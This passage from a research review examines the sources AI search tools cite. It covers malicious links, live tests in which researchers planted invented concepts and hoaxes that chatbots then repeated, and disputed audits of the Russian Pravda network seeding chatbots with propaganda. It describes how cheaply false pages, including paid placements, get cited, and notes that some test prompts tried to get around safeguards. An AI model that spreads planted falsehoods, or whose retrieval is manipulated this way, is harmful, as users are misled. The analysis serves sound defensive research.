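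Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. In summer 2025 they ran 55,936 queries through Google, Bing and six AI tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. Most queries came from trending topics and the related questions Google suggests. For Google and Bing, they counted the first page of results.

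The AI tools gave 4.3 links per answer on average, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search, and often found different websites. Of all the sites in the data, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in AI search. Some of the AI tools tended to link to less popular sites. The median site cited by Copilot ranked about 3,900th in web traffic, compared with about 750th for Google and 2,400th for Bing. But ChatGPT's median was about 710th, and a little-known site can be reliable.

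Bing scored highest on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting. Perplexity, Grok, AI Mode and Copilot scored between Bing and Google, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored below Google, with Gemini lowest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI search does not outperform ordinary search on credibility, though they write in an appendix that AI tools were "more often associated with higher factual reporting scores and credibility".

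These scores only weakly support either conclusion. The ratings covered only 9–29% of the sites each service cited. Bing did well largely because 28% of its rated citations were to bing.com, which has a good score. Wikipedia made up almost a third of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's, and it scored −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini's last place may therefore mostly reflect the raters' low opinion of Wikipedia. Raters who trusted Wikipedia more could reverse the result, even if Gemini cited the same pages.

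In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Google with eight language models and three search tools made for AI systems. They asked 100 questions and graded 3,996 cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, the author's accountability and how much advertisements got in the way. They combined the grades into a score out of 100. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast second with 83.4. Google was seventh with 79.9, and the other nine scored between 78.3 and 81.8.

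Google's middling rank is partly due to qualities that have little to do with trust, such as freshness, on which it scored lowest. On factual accuracy alone, it came fourth of the twelve, behind GPT-5, Grok and Gensee.

Jin and colleagues had a model grade the pages, guided by 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. The model's grades differed from the students' by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on which quality was being graded. Random errors of that size should largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent preference for one style of page would not. The small differences among the nine systems in the middle are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another, while GPT-5's lead is probably real. One of the researchers works for the company that owns Gensee, which came third.

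Even when the sources are equally good on average, a single bad one can do more harm in AI search because the traveller usually gets one number instead of ten results to compare.

### Dangerous links

Besides giving wrong information, a malicious source can steal a password or infect a computer. To measure this risk, Zhang and colleagues checked every website against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of 97 security vendors, and counted a site as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it.

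| Service | Share of cited websites flagged as malicious (%) |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.23 |
| Google's AI Mode | 0.25 |
| Gemini | 0.26 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32 |
| Copilot | 0.34 |
| Grok | 0.34 |
| Google | 0.23 |
| Bing | 0.42 |

By this measure, Zhang and colleagues found that AI search was not consistently more dangerous than ordinary search, although they cite a 2025 study by Luo and others as having found more malicious links in AI search. The services also tended to return the same malicious sites for the same query, which suggests that the problem is partly due to what is available on the web.

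The percentages are shares of distinct websites, not of answers, so they don't measure how often a user meets a malicious link. That is probably rare, since the most frequent malicious site appeared 137 times in a dataset with 1.4 million distinct links. The percentages also depend on how many vendors must call a site malicious. About 3% of the sites would count if one vendor were enough, and about 0.1% if three had to agree.

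More than half of the queries that led to malicious sites were about entertainment, society, finance or sport. This doesn't show that those subjects are especially risky, because entertainment, society and sport were also the most common subjects among all the queries.

VirusTotal can miss newly registered scam sites, which have no bad record yet. It also wouldn't flag the forum that carries the false Aldermere number, because the forum itself is harmless and the danger comes when the traveller calls the number.

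### Why the audits disagree

GPT-5 had the most suitable sources of the ten models in CiteTrace and the best sources in SourceBench, but the lowest credible share of the four chatbots that Vykopal and colleagues tested. Differences between versions of the product may explain much of this discrepancy. Vykopal and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, where GPT-5 could answer with or without its "thinking" mode. Of its rated sources, 86% were credible with thinking and 70% without it. The averages imply that it used thinking in about a tenth of the conversations. Seo and colleagues used the API, where GPT-5 normally reasons before it answers. A score for "GPT-5" may therefore be a poor guide to the answers that most ChatGPT users receive.

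The audits also differ in what they count as a good source. A company's product manual may pass in CiteTrace and score high in SourceBench, but have no rating at Media Bias/Fact Check. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues checked whether the answers matched the sources, so a model could do well in both audits while attributing claims to pages that don't contain them.

Seo and colleagues also could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of the citations. Downloads failed for only 20% of news pages but for 68% of forum pages and 55% of blog and social media pages, often because those sites block automated visitors. The researchers argue that the failure rates they report for citations are therefore minimums. That may be true of suitability in medicine, law and finance, where blogs and forums score badly. But about a quarter of the missing pages were PDFs and other document files.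 PDFs often come from research and official bodies, so their absence makes the models' sources look worse than they are. There is no obvious reason to think that the missing pages would have failed on fidelity more often.

Tests of the grader can miss errors like these. GPT-4o-mini mostly agreed with human annotators on samples of 200 citations for each task. But if the annotators read the same "cited_text", they too would have compared each of Claude's sources with an extract from that same source, and high agreement would not reveal the mistake.

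The choice of questions also affects what these audits find. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose communities where companies have an incentive to distort the answers, and kept only questions that other members had rated highly. Those questions probably attract more promotional pages than everyday ones do. The original discussions are usually still online, so a model that searches for a question's exact title may find a forum thread that answers it. Zhang and colleagues used trending topics, which include a lot of celebrity news and sport. Ceron and colleagues' questions are closest to ordinary use, but they are all in English and come from people who shared their conversations.

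All of these audits also predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Switching modes alone moved GPT-5's credible share by 16 points, so the product rankings have probably changed already.

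## Live tests in which researchers published false pages

A few researchers have published harmless falsehoods on the real web and asked commercial AI products about them. They wanted to find out how easily a stranger could get a page cited, which audits and laboratory attacks don't show.

### Which sites the tools cite, and who can post there

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the most extensive of these tests in October 2026. To learn which sites AI search tools rely on, they first put 120 questions, about half of them in Chinese, to ten tools in March 2026. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. More than a third of the citations came from Grok, which gave 52 per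 question, while Qwen gave fewer than seven.

Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for a large share of its citations, from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. Some tools cite their owners' sites heavily. Sites owned by Baidu, which makes Wenxin, received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations but less than 2% on the other tools. Doubao cited sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, about as heavily. On average, two tools shared only about six of their top 20 sites, so a false page that reaches one tool won't necessarily reach the others.

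For each tool, six to ten of the ten most cited sites let ordinary people publish, although not every page on those sites is user-generated. In April the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen of the platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening accounts and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or without any visible review.

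The other seven were stricter. Some required proof of identity, an existing following or a media partnership. Reddit, the most cited site on both Grok and Google's AI search, requires new users to build up a record first, and its moderators delete a lot. But strict rules may not keep out a determined deceiver. One of the three platforms that later worked best for the researchers counted as strict because it checks users' real names.

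### An invented concept in eight tools out of ten

The researchers then wrote articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented piece of space engineering that supposedly reduced a problem in fuel tanks by 94.7%. They filled the articles with made-up names and figures, so that any answer containing one must have drawn on their text. They did the same for an invented keyboard and for a real debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published one article per topic on each of nine platforms, 27 in all. For a week, they asked every tool five questions a day about each topic.

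Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that all four English-language tools did so but that the other topics mostly didn't land. The results by language bear this out:

| | Four English-language tools | Six Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that cited the invented concept | 4 | 4 |
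| Tools that cited the invented keyboard | 0 | 3 |
| Tools that cited the articles about programmers | 1 | 2 |
| Answers that cited the concept, from each tool's first citation onwards | 65 of 120 (54%) | 64 of 85 (75%) |
| Answers that repeated an invented detail about the concept, over the same days | 21 of 120 (18%) | 45 of 85 (53%) |

Grok gave 17 of the 21 English-language answers that repeated an invented detail. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search cited the articles in 35 of 88 answers but repeated a detail in only four. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the falsehood reached the reader, though an answer could convey the gist of an article without any of the details the researchers looked for.

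The percentages in the table are high partly because they leave out the days before each tool's first citation. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained an invented detail. Almost three quarters of the answers that cited a planted article were about the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

To test whether their first success was luck, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics, including a theme park, a television show and a late-night soymilk stall. This time they published one post per topic on each of the three platforms that had worked best. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained an invented detail. The rate for a single topic ranged from 0% to 58%. The topic at 0% was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread.

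Southern's summary doesn't cover this repeat, in which about five of the ten tools cited the average topic. Liu and colleagues published these results by topic, not by tool, but they name Perplexity as one of the three tools that cited the most topics. DeepSeek cited none. Eight tools cited the most successful topic, so at least three of them must have been English-language tools. Still, the 32.4% success rate reflects favourable conditions, with the best platforms and no real topics.

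Two smaller experiments looked at the number of false articles and at deletion. In the first, the researchers published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented topics, all on the same platform. The topic with one article drew 24 citations across the ten tools, the one with two drew 61, and the one with 20 drew 128. Some topics may have been easier to get cited than others, but the pattern fits the laboratory finding that the first few false pages have most of the effect. ChatGPT cited none of these articles.

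In the second, they deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking their questions. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the concept four days later, when the test ended. If a forum's moderators removed the false Aldermere number, a chatbot might keep giving it to travellers for days.

### What a $14 purchase can prove

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues posed as researchers who wanted publicity for a new paper and paid one seller $14 to promote "PedoSAT", a scientific imaging method that doesn't exist. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five platforms, from accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details, which no tool had produced before the purchase.

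This shows that a payment can lead to a cited answer in about an hour and a half. But a single attempt is very little evidence of how often that happens. If only one purchase in 20 succeeded, the researchers would still have had a 5% chance of seeing this result.

It also doesn't show that the seller has any skill. Doubao had cited the researchers' own articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which cost nothing to post, within a day of publication. A hotel that paid $14 to appear in answers about the best hotels in Shanghai would compete with thousands of real pages, while PedoSAT had no competition.

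### One page for each of 56 data voids

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested whether a single page is enough when nothing else exists on the subject. They created 56 data voids, covering the five kinds that Golebiewski and boyd describe, and published one page for each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red because red shows up better in humid haze, and the matching question was why so many small aircraft at the show were painted red. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected all 504 answers 25 days after the pages went up.

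Planted content appeared in 156 of the answers, or 31%. In 144 of those, the product cited the page. In the other 12, it either used the content without credit or listed the page without using it.

The choice of website mattered most. The researchers put 20 pages on a website that was more than six years old and had links from other sites, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that they told nobody about.

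| Host | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the 15 pages on unsubmitted sites raises the overall rate from 31% to 42.3%. Both figures depend on how many pages the researchers chose to put on each kind of site. They also apply only to people who already know the planted term or claim, since every question contained it. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children, without naming one, would be much harder to reach.

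Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to pick up the page on the established site, but only a third as likely on the new sites. These differences cancel out in the overall rates, which were between 30% and 33% for all three products, so Guerra and colleagues are right that the user's choice of model had no large effect on average. Their statistical model had no term for the interaction between product and host, so it couldn't detect the differences. Users still can't do much with this information, because they don't know in advance what kind of site a deceiver has used.

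The tone of the question made little difference either. Planted content appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, and gaps that small could be chance. It appeared somewhat more often when questions borrowed more phrases from the planted page, at 39% compared with 31% for the plain neutral version, as one would expect from search engines that match words and meanings. A seller may therefore gain a little by getting people to repeat phrases from the page.

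How a page was written seems to have mattered less than where it was hosted. Earlier work had linked statistics, references and an early summary to more citations, but pages with these features did no better than pages without them. Only ten pages lacked the features, so the test could rule out a large effect but not a smaller one.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 26.8% included some caution, such as a note that no official source had confirmed the claim. The share was higher for sceptical questions (41%) than for neutral ones (16%), but even sceptical users who received planted content usually got no warning. The main figure of 31% counts any appearance of planted content as a success for the attacker, so it includes some answers that told the reader to be careful.

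### Why 40 posts failed where one page succeeded

Another result from Fudan seems to contradict these findings. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about five obscure travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a frequently cited platform and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The frequently cited platform appeared in an answer first in all five cases. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts to appear in any answer. The least successful, a blog that the researchers hosted themselves, was not cited within a week even after 40 posts. Guerra and colleagues, however, often needed only one page on their own sites.

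The topics were different. The destinations are real places, so other pages about them exist, and each blog post also had a rival on a site that the tools already tended to cite, while most of Guerra and colleagues' pages had no rivals. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because their 15 pages on unsubmitted sites covered the same kinds of invented topics and appeared in none of 135 answers.

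Hosting and indexing probably matter more. A search engine can return a page only after indexing it, or adding it to its database. Google indexed the established site's pages and the submitted ones within two days. Liu and colleagues don't report how old their blog was, whether other sites linked to it or whether any search engine had indexed it. If none had, 40 posts had no better chance of appearing in search results than one.

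The waiting times also differed. Guerra and colleagues first saw AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, on their established site ten days after launch, and took their measurements on day 25. A seven-day test would have ended before the crawlers arrived. In their other experiments, Liu and colleagues avoided most of this wait by posting on large platforms that crawlers visit constantly.

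So both studies can be right. A scammer with an account on a busy forum can probably reach the traveller's chatbot sooner than one who starts a new website. To find out which factor matters most, researchers would have to publish pages about the same invented topic on several hosts, with and without submitting them to search engines, and check every day for a month.

### The hot-dog champion

In the best-known live test, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a joke article on his personal website in February 2026, ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. According to his report *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating his claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

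The idea of using a little-known site came from an earlier test. The search consultant Lily Ray recounts in Search Engine Journal that she had got AI tools to repeat a falsehood from her own website, but wondered whether the many links to the site had helped. Germain's site had very little traffic, but the test still worked. It also took only a day, so the wait isn't always as long as the ten days in Abu Dhabi.

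Germain's test showed that the method can work, but not how often it does. He tried one claim on one site, and no one knows how many similar attempts by other people failed and never made the news. He also had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic.

Chinese state television ran a similar demonstration in March 2026 for its annual consumer-rights programme. Its reporters invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors", and used a commercial promotion tool to publish more than a dozen articles about it. Two mainstream AI models were recommending it within hours, according to China Daily. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that several platforms were recommending it three days later.

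Chatbots began to identify both falsehoods as fake once people had written about them. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a Grok answer that describes Germain's article as deliberately fake. The blogger aritang reports that chatbots now identify Apollo-9 as the broadcaster's invention, probably because news coverage has replaced the promotional articles as the main material on the subject. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the tools had gained information about these two hoaxes, not the ability to spot new ones. According to aritang, somebody repeated the trick with a different fake product the day after the broadcast, and it worked again.

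Google responded by rewording its spam policies, which now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company says the change clarifies rules it already enforced.

### Harmless topics and missing truths

A live test can mislead people who never agreed to take part. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that over the following week, a chatbot recommended Apollo-9 to people who asked for smart wristbands. In a 2024 medical test, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of "bixonimania", an invented skin condition. Futurism reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were describing it as real within weeks, and that other researchers later cited the fake studies in peer-reviewed papers.

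The two university teams were more careful. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and emergencies, deleted their own posts within four weeks of each experiment and reported their findings to all ten AI companies. They had also bought 13 posts, which they could only ask to have removed. Guerra and colleagues took all their pages offline afterwards, but their choice of topics is easier to criticise. One page promoted a hair tool that supposedly cured headaches, and another suggested that audits of election technology enable hidden vote manipulation, which is close to what real conspiracy theorists say. The election page was on an unsubmitted site and never appeared in an answer, but the researchers couldn't have been sure beforehand that it wouldn't.

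The Cornell Tech team chose to post no false text on the real web, which is the safest policy. But the risk of a live test seems small enough to accept if the test uses a term that nobody would look up by accident, and if the researchers take the false pages down and keep checking the AI models' answers afterwards.

Choosing such terms limits what the tests can prove, because no true page competes with the false one. The one real debate Fudan tested, about junior programmers, hints at the effect of competition. After a tool's first citation, 19% of answers on that topic cited a planted article and 4% repeated an invented detail, compared with 63% and 32% for the invented concept. This compares single topics, and the questions also differed, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to competition.

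The rates could also be too low for some real attacks. A scammer can publish more than one page, use old accounts and keep trying for months. Scammers also have no reason to avoid subjects that matter to people, and harmless tests can't measure whether AI tools are more careful with those subjects.

If Aldermere does list a refund number, the false number competes with a real one, so the rates from Fudan and Abu Dhabi probably overstate the traveller's risk. Researchers could study this competition without deceiving anyone about anything important. For instance, they could publish a wrong room number for their own laboratory and test whether chatbots give it instead of the right one on the university's website.

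## Disputed measurements of Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The live tests mostly avoided politics, where a government may want people to believe a false story and can pay for many pages. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy Russian propaganda in bulk. In March 2025, one audit reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. That October, another reported 5%. Much of the difference comes from the questions the researchers chose.

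### A news network with hardly any readers

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, describes the network in the most detail in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It counted 97 sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations such as NATO and leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. The sites publish nothing original; software copies and translates articles from Russian state media such as RT and TASS, and posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the network in February 2024, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

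The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project picked ten sites at random, counted 2,134 articles over 48 hours and scaled that count up to 97 sites and a full year. One site, in Serbian, published 1,112 of those articles, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten combined, so the true total is probably above 3.6 million. The counts date from January and February 2025, but other organisations often quote the figure as the total for 2024.

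Few people read this material. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites have no search box, their scrolling often fails, and their translation software turns BRICS, the group of emerging economies, into "BRIKS". The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was software, including the programs that collect text for training language models. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it in a search.

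This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is indirect. A badly built site with no readers could also come from a contractor whose client pays by the article. The American Sunlight Project says the network started in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but in a footnote to the same report it gives early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also suggests two other motives that are compatible with the first, which are to saturate the web and to make people see the same story in several places. Some of the material reaches people indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, 79% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

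John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow whose stories the Pravda network republishes, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that he wants to influence AI, but it doesn't show that the people who run the Pravda sites built them for that purpose.

### A third or a twentieth

*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was the first audit of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test that April, partly in response, and reported it in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025).

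| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each in an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" version | 13 yes-or-no questions: five from NewsGuard, three on well-known claims, five on obscure ones |
| Answers | 450 | 416 (each chatbot got each question eight times) |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the story as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming the false claim |
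| Failures | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers with a link to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Openness | A few sample questions, no results by chatbot | All questions and data |

The two audits differ far more on failures than on links. One reason is that a third of NewsGuard's questions imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's report gives only the total, so the rates in this example are invented. If chatbots failed on 10% of innocent questions, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones, the average would be 33%, but someone who just wanted to know whether a story was true would get a false answer only 10% of the time.

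A single word in a question can affect the answer. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had blocked Donald Trump's social media app. He hadn't, since the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site. The wording may not explain the whole difference. By late April, NewsGuard's report had been online for weeks, and a chatbot that searched for the story could find it there, labelled as false. The same may be true of the other four questions the researchers took from NewsGuard.

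The subject of the question matters even more. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a famous Kremlin claim that many journalists have debunked, no chatbot linked to a Pravda site. When they asked the same about Armenia, Microsoft's Copilot linked to one all eight times. Copilot linked to Pravda in 20 of 40 answers to obscure questions and in none of 24 answers about well-known claims. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda. An auditor could truthfully report a rate of 0%, 8% or 50% from this dataset, depending on which chatbots and questions they counted.

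The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. Asking Copilot the same question eight times shows how consistent its answers are, but little about how it would answer other questions. All 34 links to Pravda came from five combinations of chatbot and question, and two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini. With a different set of 13 questions, the 5% could easily have been 2% or 15%.

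### What NewsGuard says in reply

Alyukov and colleagues blame the few bad answers on data voids. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would turn up for all kinds of questions, including those about the well-known claims. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for treating chatbots that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. The complaint about the withheld questions is fair, but the one about scoring seems overstated. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the story as misinformation counts as a success, while one that tells the false story and then advises caution counts as a failure.

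Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, largely accepts the data-void explanation in *AI and Data Voids* but says that propagandists exploit the voids. Chatbots did well on heavily reported events. When asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all the leading chatbots except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces. They did worse when Russian media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and claimed that a missile strike on a Ukrainian city had killed him. Nobody had written about him before, so the first pages about him were all false, and several chatbots repeated the story.

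Sadeghi also cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre, in which chatbots were especially likely to link to Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The network publishes in dozens of languages, and far fewer journalists write in Gaelic than in English. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so the low rate they found may not hold for those languages.

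NewsGuard has a commercial interest in people thinking the problem is large. In the same article, Sadeghi promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that supplies AI companies with debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites. This interest doesn't make NewsGuard's count wrong, and a year and a half later the company helped produce a result much more favorable to chatbots. But the interest is a good reason to want the full list of questions, so that someone else could check whether NewsGuard chose the hardest ones.

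Both sides therefore agree that chatbots mostly fail on obscure stories, but the pattern across questions can't show why, because a successful grooming campaign should also do best where its pages have little competition. Guerra and colleagues found in their live test that one page can be enough when nothing else exists on a subject. Alyukov and colleagues' better argument is that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. A campaign targeting subjects with little coverage would presumably be more selective.

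NewsGuard's own findings also suggest that the Pravda sites may make little difference to what chatbots say. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site, while about 151 repeated a false story, so at least 95 repeated one without such a link. The chatbots could have picked up those stories elsewhere, since the network only republishes what others have already put out. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites. Sadeghi takes this as a sign of how thoroughly the falsehoods have spread.

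### Links, falsehoods and warnings

News reports often measure how much propaganda a chatbot repeats by counting its links to propaganda sites, but an answer can link to such a site without repeating its claims. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues collected, four used the link to support a false claim. Another 20 called the claim unverified, connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, or, in one case, named Pravda itself as a disinformation site. The remaining ten are harder to classify because they presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader would not learn from them that the claim was false, and might think that two honest newspapers disagreed about it.

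A chatbot can also direct readers to propaganda while debunking it. When NewsGuard asked whether Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, one chatbot correctly answered that there was no definitive evidence of this, but its listed sources included three Pravda articles claiming he had.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, counted only links. For its report *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source that the institute attributes to the Russian state, and many of those outlets are under EU sanctions. Only two links in the study went to the Pravda network, so an audit that looked for Pravda alone would have found almost no problem. An audit that looked only for RT's own address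 would have missed an RT article that ChatGPT cited from an Azerbaijani website in reply to the same question in three languages.

Wording had a clear effect here too. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, such as what the main obstacles to peace were, 18% of answers to biased questions ("Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?") and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. Some of these citations may have been appropriate. A chatbot explaining Russia's demands in peace talks could reasonably link to a Russian government statement, as long as it makes clear whose statement it is. Maristany de las Casas didn't measure how many answers were false, and says outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

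A larger study by the British think tank Demos examined how chatbots treated the source in their answers. Nilsson-Julien reported the results for Euronews in July 2026, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. Miller, who co-wrote the study, says in *AI Manipulation* that the researchers collected 3,000 answers from five models.

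In 52% of the answers, the model rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. In 16.6%, it endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. This category is broader than NewsGuard's "misinformation", so comparing 16.6% with NewsGuard's 33.6% doesn't show that chatbots had improved by half. OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model, GPT-4.1 mini, that was never part of ChatGPT. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already a year old. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but denies that this shows Russia rigged the websites to fool them.

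All these audits start from propaganda and devise a question that might elicit it. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tried to remove the auditor's choice. Their software samples documented Kremlin propaganda and news items, generates questions automatically and scores the answers of five prominent models. They found substantially lower rates of propaganda-aligned answers and of links to propaganda outlets than the earlier small studies suggest. The rates were especially low for questions that resemble ordinary searches about Ukraine. Their study is probably the best guide to what most users see, though automatically generated questions may miss the obscure stories on which chatbots do worst.

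### The 2026 audit with NPR

Chatbots did much better in NewsGuard's latest test, run with the American broadcaster NPR. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, which used a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, NewsGuard put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

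The large increase from 48% in March 2025 doesn't by itself prove that the chatbots improved, because the new test left out the malign questions. If none of the 150 answers to those questions in 2025 debunked the stories, the chatbots must have debunked them in 72% of their other answers, almost the same as in 2026. That assumption is extreme, and the chatbots probably did improve somewhat.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which the earlier audits did not. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's did not. So a chatbot seems better than a page of links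 for checking a suspicious story. Google objected that questions like these are rare, and that many "failed" answers gave useful context.

Some answers were hard to classify as successes or failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunkings.

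### Campaigns by other states

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, has the most alarming figure for other countries. In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan, and found "state-aligned propaganda" among the sources of 57% of answers. But Al Jazeera alone came up 52% of the time. FDD classes it as propaganda because Qatar funds it and members of the ruling family run it. The figure would be far lower if Al Jazeera were counted as a real news organisation with a Qatari slant. FDD also counted links rather than false claims, and ended every question with an instruction to cite sources.

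FDD's explanation is more useful than the 57% figure. It says that many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI systems, while state media are free. FDD cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. A chatbot can therefore encounter a data void even on a subject that dozens of good reporters have covered. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 results of a Google search for the same question.

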